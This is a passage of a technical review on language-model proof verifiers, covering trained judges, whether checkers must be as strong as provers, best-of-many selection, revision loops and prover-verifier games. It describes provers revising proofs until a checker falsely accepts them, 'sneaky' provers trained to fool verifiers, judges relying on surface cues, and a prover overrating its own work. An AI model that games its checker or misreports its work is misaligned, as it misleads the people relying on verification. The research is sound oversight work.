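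> 2 × 63.2 × 100 ÷ (63.2 + 100) = 77.5

which is still below 79.1. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives 78.8. A majority vote could have raised either model's TPR, but Kong and colleagues report no such test.

The small sample is a bigger concern. With one pass each, the trained verifier judged about 74 of the 94 proofs correctly and GPT-5.5 judged 69 or 70. The trained verifier led only on the valid proofs, accepting about 28 of 34 while GPT-5.5 accepted 21 or 22, and GPT-5.5 was slightly better at catching flawed proofs. A lead that rests on six or seven proofs could easily shrink in another sample.

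Part of the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 probably comes from learning the experts' marking standard. On the full VerifierBench, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness. Training on 2,000 annotations teaches a verifier which omissions the experts tolerate, while GPT-5.5 had only the written instructions. The test proofs were labelled by experts working to the same protocol, so this training helps on the test as well.

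The verifier was tested on proofs it hadn't seen, but it may have seen some of the problems in training. Kong and colleagues held out individual proofs but don't claim to have held out whole problems. The extra training proofs were all for ProverBench problems, at least 31 of which also appear in VerifierBench. Before judging a new attempt at a problem, the verifier may therefore have trained on several other attempts at it, with experts' notes on where they went wrong. This is acceptable for a grader that will only ever mark the same 245 problems, but the 82.1 is likely too optimistic for new ones.

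Two other features of the test make its figures hard to compare with those elsewhere. The trained verifier sees a reference solution, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the frontier models saw one in this comparison. The 94 proofs also seem unusual. The untrained Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 95.2% of valid proofs on the full VerifierBench but only 76.1% here, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also accepted a far smaller share here. Either these valid proofs were harder than most to recognize as valid, or the test conditions had changed.

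Even with these reservations, the training did more than make the model stricter or more lenient. A change in strictness alone would raise one rate and lower the other, but after the repaired proofs were added, both rates were well above the untrained model's. A little of this improvement may arise because the benchmark favours proofs on which the untrained model's verdicts were unstable.

### Checking the checker's reasons

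In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used a reward for giving sound reasons. Their model, DeepSeekMath-V2, both writes and checks proofs, and it reached gold-medal level on contest problems.

They started with 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked experts to score a random selection. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward for the score is

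> R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A second factor, R_format, is 1 if the review is in the required form and 0 if it isn't. With this reward, a checker that gives every proof 0.5 never earns less than half a point. If the three scores are equally common, it earns 0.67 on average, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0 or always answering 1.

To make the verifier's reasons count, the team had experts score a set of its reviews. The experts judged whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. The team then trained a *meta-verifier* to give similar scores, and included its score, R_meta, in the verifier's reward:

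> reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a review that gives the right score for an invented reason now gets little or no reward. On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The 0.96 may be too high, because the meta-verifier measured the quality after the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it. Kong and colleagues did get more accurate verdicts by rewarding reasons, but the gain was only about three proofs, so the two results don't really conflict.

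### Labels without experts

As a prover improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, and expert labels become slower and more expensive. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier reviews a new proof n times.
2. Whenever a review reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses the review m times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If at least k of the reviews with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

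This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If the verifier notices a certain error in only one review out of five, it will still notice it at least once in 20 reviews about 99% of the time, and the meta-verifier then only has to recognise the error as real. The proof becomes a training example from which the verifier can learn to catch such errors more often. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels were in line with expert judgement in quality checks.

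The method can't help with an error that the verifier never detects. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and the next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting it. Occasional expert labels would still help find such errors.

The prover's training uses the verifier too. Shao and colleagues had found that a prover asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They made self-assessment part of the task. The prover writes a proof and then a review of it, and earns

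> reward = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

where R_score and R_meta now measure the prover's review of its own work. A fatally flawed proof that the prover scores as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate review earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate review earns 1. For a proof that deserves 0.5, an accurate review brings the total to 0.62, while claiming a perfect score brings at most 0.50. The prover therefore does best if it repairs whatever faults it can find and reports the rest.

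None of this shows that a *small* verifier is enough. DeepSeekMath-V2 was built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, which has about 671 billion parameters, 19 times as many as Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Shao and colleagues also judged their system mainly by the proofs it wrote, and did not report the verifier's TPR and TNR or a comparison with other companies' models as verifiers. Kong and colleagues have since applied some of the same ideas to a much smaller model.

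### A judge with 8 billion parameters

In June 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues released a much smaller judge, OPC-R1-8B. They trained it from R1-Qwen3-8B on 1,733 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, with the human labels as the reward. The test set had 292 proofs, all of problems that were not in the training set. They also tested the judge on 560 proofs of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, because the training data came almost entirely from school-level contests. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

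| Judge | Test set, one verdict | Test set, majority of five | Putnam, one verdict | Putnam, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

On the test set, training closed most of the gap to GPT-5. With majority voting over five verdicts, the small judge matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and came within three points of GPT-5. Voting added over four points to the trained judge's score but less than one to the untrained model's, which suggests that a larger share of the trained judge's mistakes were random.

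Little of what the judge learned from school-level proofs carried over to undergraduate ones. On Putnam proofs, the gain from training fell from 13 points to 3 for a single verdict, and GPT-5 was almost 9 points ahead of the judge. The judge kept up with Gemini 2.5 Pro there only because Gemini also did badly.

Another problem with the test set is that a judge can score fairly well on it without checking any mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, an NVIDIA study from November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs. The classifier can't follow an argument, but it judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, almost 5 points more than Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried a simple rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", otherwise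 accepts it if the proof contains a row of three dashes, and rejects everything else. The rule scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1.

The rule works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes. A judge trained on similar proofs can learn the same cues. Nobody knows how much OPC-R1-8B relies on these cues, but a judge that relied on them would lose some of its advantage on a different collection, as OPC-R1-8B did on the Putnam proofs.

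Later work also found that small verifiers' results depend heavily on their training data. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained another judge, ProofVerifier-8B, from the same 8-billion-parameter base model as OPC-R1-8B. OPC-R1-8B did better on the Open Proof Corpus, but ProofVerifier-8B had the higher average across that set and ProofBench, so OPC-R1-8B must have done much worse on ProofBench.

*LeanPRM* trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on labels grounded in the formal language Lean. When used to pick a correct proof from 16 attempts at an IMO-GradingBench problem, the verifier succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A second verifier, trained the same way on labels from PRM800K, an older collection of marked solution steps, succeeded 33.2% of the time. It did worse because it accepted about 79% of all proofs, when only 30% were correct. The Lean-based labels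 helped, but the verifier trained on them still beat chance by only 3.5 points.

Doubling the checker's size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't raise its score on Hard2Verify. Among answers in a readable format, the smaller version scored 75.1 and the larger one 74.7. The larger one also gave more unreadable answers, 9% compared with 2%.

### Better verdicts, but better mathematics?

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the Open Proof Corpus with a verdict-only reward. They then tested it on two datasets. The first had 204 graded proofs from three 2025 contests, few of them valid. The second had solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, and half of the solutions had the right final answer.

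Both tests measured *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. For the 19 problems, "correct" means only that the final answer is right. By that standard, a judge that accepts solutions at random has a precision of 50%. Each verdict was the majority of five votes. The OPC prompt comes from the Open Proof Corpus, and GIMO is the strict prompt that led many models to reject valid proofs in the study by Naik and colleagues.

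| Judge | Contest proofs: precision | Contest proofs: valid ones accepted | Final answers: precision | Final answers: right ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained, OPC prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained, OPC prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained, GIMO prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained, OPC prompt | 46.3% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 50.3% |

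After training, the judge's precision on contest proofs more than doubled, and the judge still accepted nearly all the valid proofs. On the final-answer problems, precision rose by only 2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

After training, the judge accepted far fewer solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong. The percentages imply that its acceptance rate fell from about 67% to about 17% for solutions with right answers, and from about 44% to about 10% for those with wrong answers. The ratio between the two rates rose only from 1.5 to 1.7, so an acceptance was almost as weak a sign of a right answer as before.

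Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the judge had learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications, and had become better calibrated, without reasoning any better about the mathematics. The GIMO results support this explanation. Telling the untrained model to be strict produced nearly the same figures on both tests. The contest proofs may also reward a judge for recognising style, since Gemini wrote most of the valid ones.

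Final answers are an imperfect test of a proof checker. A good checker should reject a right answer that rests on a bad argument, so a low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a fault. But a solution with a wrong answer always contains an error, and a judge that had become better at finding mathematical errors should have accepted relatively fewer of these. GPT-OSS-120B, without special training, reached a precision of 86.2%, so the errors were there to find. (It had written some of the solutions itself, which may have affected its score.)

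The training may also have been too limited to teach much mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues propose more training on harder proofs. They judged the Open Proof Corpus labels too noisy to train GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts already matched the labels 87.7% of the time, not far below the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. Improving a verifier this way requires labels more reliable than its own verdicts, so the supply of proofs carefully marked by experts may limit this training more than model size does.

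Training did have one clear practical benefit, which is that it made the judge less likely to fail because of a poorly worded prompt. Before training, the judge's F1 (standard, not balanced) on the contest proofs was 37 with the OPC prompt and 69 with GIMO. After training with each prompt, the scores were 69 and 65. On ProofBench, the trained judge also did somewhat better than the untrained model with GIMO (70 compared with 64), though GPT-OSS-120B reached 76 without training.

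The verifier trained by Kong and colleagues had better training material than NVIDIA's judge, including expert notes on each error and repaired versions of flawed proofs, so it may well have learned more mathematics. But it was tested on proofs from the same source as its training data, marked to the same standard, and NVIDIA's judge also improved greatly when measured only against experts' labels. Testing the verifier on solutions to new problems with known answers would be an easy way to find out whether it learned more than the experts' marking habits.

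## How strong must the checker be compared with the prover?

A weak checker can fail against a strong prover. If checking draws on the same skill as proving, a model that is weak at proving will also be weak at checking. And if strong provers make subtler mistakes, even a good checker will miss more of them. The risk grows when the prover makes dozens of attempts, because the checker only has to accept one flawed proof for an error to get through.

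### Do better provers make better checkers?

Kong and colleagues compared proving and checking on 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in their benchmarks for both. Eleven models (again counting GPT-5.5 at two effort settings as two) tried to prove all 31 statements and judged 91 existing proofs of the same statements. All figures in the table are percentages except in the last row. A rejection earns full credit only if its reasons match the expert's.

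| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Credit for rejecting flawed proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62 | 53 | 64 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 60 | 53 | 60 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 96 | 47 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 68 | 63 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 99 | 41 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36 | 82 | 58 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34 | 80 | 50 | 61 |
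| Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 92 | 44 | 60 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 22 | 96 | 34 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 96 | 32 | 49 |
| **Rank correlation with proving** | | −0.492 | 0.784 | 0.214 |

A rank correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order in both columns, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Better provers judged flawed proofs more accurately but tended to accept fewer valid ones, and they were hardly better at checking overall.

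These three results are compatible because balanced F1 depends on performance on both flawed and valid proofs, and the better provers are better at judging flawed proofs but worse at judging valid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed proofs, but its acceptance rate for valid proofs was 43 points lower, so its balanced F1 was 5 points lower.

Part of the 0.784 correlation may reflect strictness rather than skill at finding errors. If we use balanced accuracy instead, the correlation with proving is −0.16, and GPT-5.5-xhigh (58%) scores below GPT-OSS-120B (64%). However, strictness alone can't explain GPT-5.5-xhigh's score of 64 on flawed proofs. A rejection for the wrong reasons earns only half credit, so a model that blindly rejected every proof would score about 50. GPT-5.5-xhigh must therefore have correctly identified many of the errors.

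With only 11 models, the correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

- 0.35 to 0.94 for rejecting flawed proofs
- −0.84 to 0.15 for accepting valid proofs
- −0.44 to 0.72 for balanced F1.

The link between proving and rejecting flawed proofs is therefore probably real, but it could be modest or very strong. The other two correlations could be positive or negative. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the two GPT-5.5 settings as separate models. A few models also strongly affect the correlations. Without the two smaller models at the bottom of the table, the correlation with rejecting flawed proofs falls to 0.60, and the one with balanced F1 changes from 0.21 to −0.44. If we instead drop only GPT-5.5-high, the correlation with balanced F1 rises to 0.38.

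The proving scores have errors of their own, because they come from the automatic grader that Kong and colleagues trained and not from experts.

Intern-S2-Preview-35B proved almost four times as many statements as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two are within two points of each other on every measure of checking. Their proving scores would not have helped someone choose between them as a small checker.

A model may also miss a kind of error that it rarely makes. Structural errors, such as unfinished arguments, accounted for only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs on the proving benchmark, but 25 of the 112 errors it missed as a checker. The comparison is loose because several models wrote the proofs it checked, and some of them may leave arguments unfinished far more often than GPT-5.5 does.

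### Evidence from a wider range of models

Pandit and colleagues (2025) tested models that differ much more in ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught 79% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify. GPT-5-mini caught 67%, o3 62%, GPT-OSS-20B 57%, Qwen3-235B 48%, Claude Sonnet 4 44%, Kimi K2 28%, GPT-4.1 14% and Llama-3.3-70B 10%. They note that this ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a checker needs some minimum of that ability.

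It seems plausible that better provers make better checkers, but the evidence includes proofs from only three of the models. GPT-5 wrote the best proofs, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and they ranked in the same order as checkers. Three models would match like this by chance one time in six. For the other models, the claim relies on their general reputation in mathematics. Models that reason at length also tend to do better at both tasks, so the two skills could improve together without one depending on the other.

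Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well 15 models solve problems and how well they check solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each model's solving ability from 64 attempts at every problem, then had every model judge solutions by all 15. The mathematics part used 2,347 problems with known answers and counted a worked solution as correct if its final answer was right, so it did not test proof checking.

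Overall, better solvers were better checkers, but the pattern depended on how hard the problem was. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, checking improved steadily with solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, which they solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% as solving ability increased. On easy problems, accuracy rose sharply once a checker could solve about 90% of them.

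The written reviews suggest that solving ability matters because checkers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems their own solution was often wrong, and 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. A checker can't use this shortcut on a proof, because the statement is given and there is no answer to compare. Solving and checking may therefore be more closely linked in this study than for proofs.

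This may be one reason Zhou and colleagues found a strong overall relationship and Kong and colleagues a weak one. The range of models tested is probably another. A model with 2 billion parameters differs from one with 72 billion in almost every way. Most models in the 2026 test were among the best available, and differences in strictness can easily hide the smaller differences in ability between them.

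### Are a strong prover's errors harder to catch?

Zhou and colleagues found that the prover's strength had a large effect on how often a verifier caught wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the gap didn't arise simply because the strong model failed on harder problems.

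Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a Llama solution is correct by about 3.1 (1 ÷ 0.32). For a Qwen3-32B solution, the factor would be about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.83), so approval would be almost no evidence that the solution is correct.

Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong solvers would make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model look for surface errors in all the solutions, it found fewer in those from stronger solvers.

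Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the drop. When the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution counts as an error, and a checker that accepts it appears mistaken. Strong models make few real errors, so these cases could make up a larger share of their apparent errors. But this is unlikely to account for a fall from 68% to 17%.

The choice of checker mattered less when the prover was strong, but only because all the checkers did badly. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard solutions they judge wrong. When strong models wrote the solutions, the two filters gave similar results, and neither raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points. A small checker could therefore match a large one in a study because neither can find the errors.

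A good checker helps a weak prover much more than a strong prover. On one group of 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

Pandit and colleagues compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on actual proofs, as both provers and checkers. All three caught errors by Claude, the weakest prover, more easily than errors by the other two. But GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, even though GPT-5 was the best prover and wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini.

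Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on an earlier error as incorrect, so a checker that spots the first error can correctly reject all the steps that depend on it. A prover whose early mistakes make many later steps incorrect may seem easy to check for this reason alone.

### Checking one's own work

Developers often use one model as both prover and checker, which is cheap and convenient, but the checker may miss the kinds of errors the prover makes.

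Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Both results could reflect a bias towards its own work, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's errors, so those errors may simply be harder to detect. GPT-5 accepted correct steps at about the same rate regardless of who wrote them.

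Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost every correct step from any of the three models. It was a lenient checker in general, so we can't infer much about self-checking from its leniency toward its own steps.

These results don't show that self-checking is always worse than checking by another model of similar strength. The clearer problem is that Shao and colleagues' prover rated its own proof too highly when it assessed the proof as part of writing it.

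### Is checking a step easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checkers may not need to be as powerful as frontier provers.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because even a useless checker would do well on it. If a prover writes a share s of its steps correctly, then

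> share of steps judged correctly = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

A checker that marks every step as correct without reading it has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores exactly s, the same as the prover. To do better, a checker only has to catch a few errors without rejecting many correct steps.

Llama-3.3-70B shows how low this bar is. In the whole of Hard2Verify, 58.1% of the steps are correct. Llama accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and caught 10.1% of the incorrect ones, so it judged

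> 0.581 × 0.984 + 0.419 × 0.101 = 61.4%

of the steps correctly. That is more than the 58.1% that the three provers wrote correctly, yet Llama missed nine errors out of ten.

The marking rule also favours checking. A prover that goes wrong in step 3 gets no credit for any later step that relies on it, while a checker that notices the mistake gets credit for rejecting all those steps. Each model checked only its own work, so the comparison can't show whether a weaker model could have checked it.

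In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B rejected 77% of the flawed solutions by the three larger models and accepted 90% of the valid ones. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions. GPT-OSS-20B is probably a much weaker prover than GPT-5, although Pandit and colleagues didn't measure this, so the result suggests that a checker can be useful even when the prover is stronger.

### One checker, many attempts

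A false-acceptance rate describes what happens to one flawed proof. But a prover that fails can try again, and developers often have it make many attempts and keep one that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts each flawed proof with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, then after N flawed attempts

> chance that at least one flawed proof passes = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Flawed attempts | Checker accepts 14% | Checker accepts 5% | Checker accepts 1% |
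|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 8 | 70% | 34% | 8% |
| 32 | 99% | 81% | 28% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the prompt ensemble accepts 14% of flawed proofs, and GPT-5.2 at high effort accepts 5%. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore almost three times as likely to accept a single flawed attempt, but given 32 flawed attempts, each checker will probably accept at least one. Keeping that risk below 5% would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.16%, far lower than either model's.

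Suppose a prover makes 33 attempts and only one of them is valid. A checker that accepts the valid proof and 14% of the others will accept an average of 4.5 flawed proofs. If it accepts only 5% of the others, that average falls to 1.6. In either case, a proof chosen at random from those accepted would usually be flawed.

The table is too pessimistic because real mistakes are not independent. A prover may repeat the same wrong idea in most of its attempts, and a checker that catches the error once will tend to catch it every time. In the extreme case, where all 32 attempts get the same verdict, the chance that a flawed proof passes stays at 14% or 5%.

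Most cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts half of the flawed proofs on one problem in five, and 5% of them on the rest. Its overall rate is still 14%, but with 32 attempts per problem, a flawed proof gets through on

> 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 85%

of the problems instead of 99%.

Checking one proof repeatedly also has limited benefit, because the checks are correlated and tend to miss the same errors. This happened with the eight-pass verifier that Kong and colleagues trained.

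A stronger prover helps in one respect, because if it solves a problem on most attempts, the checker has few flawed proofs to accept. The danger of accepting a flawed proof is greatest on problems just beyond the prover's reach, where all or nearly all attempts are flawed, and so are most of the proofs the checker accepts.

### Picking the best of many proofs

A checker given several proofs of one statement can compare them instead of judging each one alone. Mahdavi and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a proof in the NVIDIA study, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. In the first, a model judged each proof up to 32 times, and the proof with the highest average score was chosen. In the second, a tournament, the model compared proofs two at a time, and the proof with the most wins was chosen.

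Earlier studies disagreed about which method was better. Mahdavi and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B on two collections, one of 60 problems with 8 proofs each and one of 29 problems with 16 proofs each. Neither method was consistently better. Results improved with more judgements per proof, up to about 32. Reference solutions and marking schemes didn't help, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. Averaging the scores of different judges rarely beat the best single judge. The second collection is too small to support firm conclusions, because one problem changes the score by more than 3 points and only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof.

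With 256 proofs, comparing every pair takes 32,640 comparisons, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192 judgements. Mahdavi and colleagues reduced the total by combining the two methods. A knockout tournament first cut the proofs to 16, which took 240 comparisons because each one eliminated a proof. The model then judged each of the remaining 16 proofs 32 times, which took another 512 calls.

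One test combined a tournament with a larger search on a single problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. GPT-OSS-120B wrote and checked all the proofs. The combined method picked a correct proof half the time, while a tournament without the larger search never did. Here a checker no stronger than the prover made good use of many attempts, but this was only one problem, and there were at least some correct proofs to find.

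Mahdavi and colleagues produced the 48 flawed proofs by running large-scale searches with GPT-OSS on two harder problems from the same contest. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, or 15%. On Hard2Verify, it had accepted only 6% of the flawed solutions, although stronger provers had written them.

Selection could explain the difference, since GPT-OSS had already favoured the proofs it found most convincing, and these may also convince other models. Harder problems could also explain it, and with a sample of only 48, some of it may be chance. Whatever the cause, a checker stronger than the prover can still be unreliable on proofs selected by a search.

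### Refining a proof until the checker accepts it

In many systems, the prover revises its proof in response to the checker's criticism and submits it again. This should fix real errors, but it also gives the prover information about what the checker will accept.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called a *cognitive well*, in which repeated revision settles on a wrong proof that the prover and the system's own grader both rate as essentially right. The grader treats the fatal flaw as minor, so nothing pushes the prover to abandon the approach. In a *cognitive plateau*, by contrast, the grader keeps finding real faults that the prover can't fix.

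Dang and colleagues' main example is a system by Huang and Yang that revises a proof until its grader accepts it five times in a row. Luong and colleagues tested the system on 30 hard olympiad-style problems, with up to 100 parallel runs per problem. Its grader accepted proofs for 28 of the 30 problems. According to Dang and colleagues, most of these proofs were completely wrong, and human graders gave the system 24% of the available marks.

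When Dang and colleagues ran the same system once per problem, it produced accepted proofs for only 15 of the 30 problems. An automatic grader with reference solutions gave full marks to 14 of these proofs and zero to the other. The grader was probably too generous, because 14 perfect solutions would be worth 47% of the marks. Allowing up to 100 runs per problem raised the number of problems with accepted proofs from 15 to 28, and many of the extra acceptances must have been false.

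The one proof that scored zero openly admitted that it was incomplete and claimed only two partial results. In 20 repeat checks, the system's grader accepted it six times. When Dang and colleagues deleted the admission, the grader never accepted it. They think the admission led the grader to check whether the partial results were true instead of whether the proof solved the problem. If each check has a 30% chance of accepting such a proof, five acceptances in a row will happen about once in 400 tries. A system with up to 100 runs, each with many rounds of revision, may make enough tries for this to happen.

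### Does the remedy have to be a stronger checker?

Dang and colleagues used one model in every role of their system and tried to avoid cognitive wells by changing what the grader sees and how strict it is. When a proof stalls, the system picks out the unproved claims the proof depends on. Fresh copies of the model then try to prove each claim and its opposite without seeing the original proof. If one of them proves the opposite, the prover is told that its approach was wrong.

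With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, removing this step and spending the computing budget on more attempts and revisions lowered the score on the 30 problems from 55% to 34.3%. Repeated runs with a cheaper model suggest that scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, so a drop of 21 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions used the same model, so the better result didn't require a stronger checker.

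The evidence for their explanation is weaker. They believe that a flawed proof "contaminates" the model's judgement of the claims inside it. In a test of 73 such claims, the model settled 30 when it saw them alone and 25 when it also saw the original problem and earlier attempts. They stress that 20 of the 30 were no longer settled with the extra material, but the totals imply that 15 others were settled only with it. Changes in both directions suggest that much of the difference was random, and a net loss of five claims could easily be chance. Also, "settled" means only that the system's own grader gave a high enough mark.

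Dang and colleagues compared three versions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, counting a proof as valid if its grade was 6 or 7.

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Human grade band matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Strict prompt, with three attempted solutions | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Standard prompt, with reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

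The strict grader agreed least with the human grades, but it worked better inside the system than the version with attempted solutions. A false rejection only triggers another round of work, which may improve the proof, while a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong answer. The best checker for a proof-search system may therefore do poorly on an ordinary grading benchmark. Developers who pick a small checker by its balanced accuracy could easily choose one that is too lenient for this use.

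### Training provers to be easier to check

Developers can train the prover to write arguments that a weaker model can check, instead of strengthening the checker. In a *prover-verifier game*, a large model learns to play an honest role, in which it tries to convince a small verifier of correct answers, and a "sneaky" role, in which it tries to convince the verifier of wrong ones. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution and learns to tell them apart. Over several rounds, the honest prover should learn a style that the sneaky one can't imitate.

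A successful game has two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts the honest prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. *Soundness* means that no argument will make the verifier accept a wrong answer. Soundness is much more demanding than a low average rate of false acceptance, and a checker needs it when a prover can search for the checker's weaknesses.

The training reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues on grade-school problems. A model trained in a prover-verifier game answered 60% of them correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax".

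Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was built on Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

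The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. A prover trained in an ordinary game reached 22.3%. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of the split, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have hurt its accuracy.

The experiment shows that the tax is avoidable on easy problems, but it doesn't show that a weak checker can safely trust the translated solutions. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator still found convincing wrong solutions, though it needed more steps, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to follow.

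The method would be harder to apply to proofs. Grade-school problems have an answer key, so a program can tell honest solutions from sneaky ones and reward each role correctly. When the task is to prove a given statement, an honest proof and a sneaky one end with the same conclusion. Training would need a reliable judge of the argument itself, which is what the small verifier was supposed to become.

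## What does a gold medal show about checking?

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and several reportedly earned perfect scores in 2026. Some of these systems write many drafts and check them before submitting one. A high score does not show that this checking is reliable, because the markers see only the submitted proofs, not the drafts a system rejected or the mistakes its checker would have missed.

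### How the olympiad marks proofs

Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

The IMO calls its marking process *coordination*. vEnhance (2025), who has worked as a coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, with points for the usual kinds of partial progress. Coordinators then settle each mark by consulting the scheme, the national team leaders and, to keep marks consistent, the other coordinators on the same problem.

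### The gold-level results of 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said his company's model had followed the contestants' rules. He said it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language.

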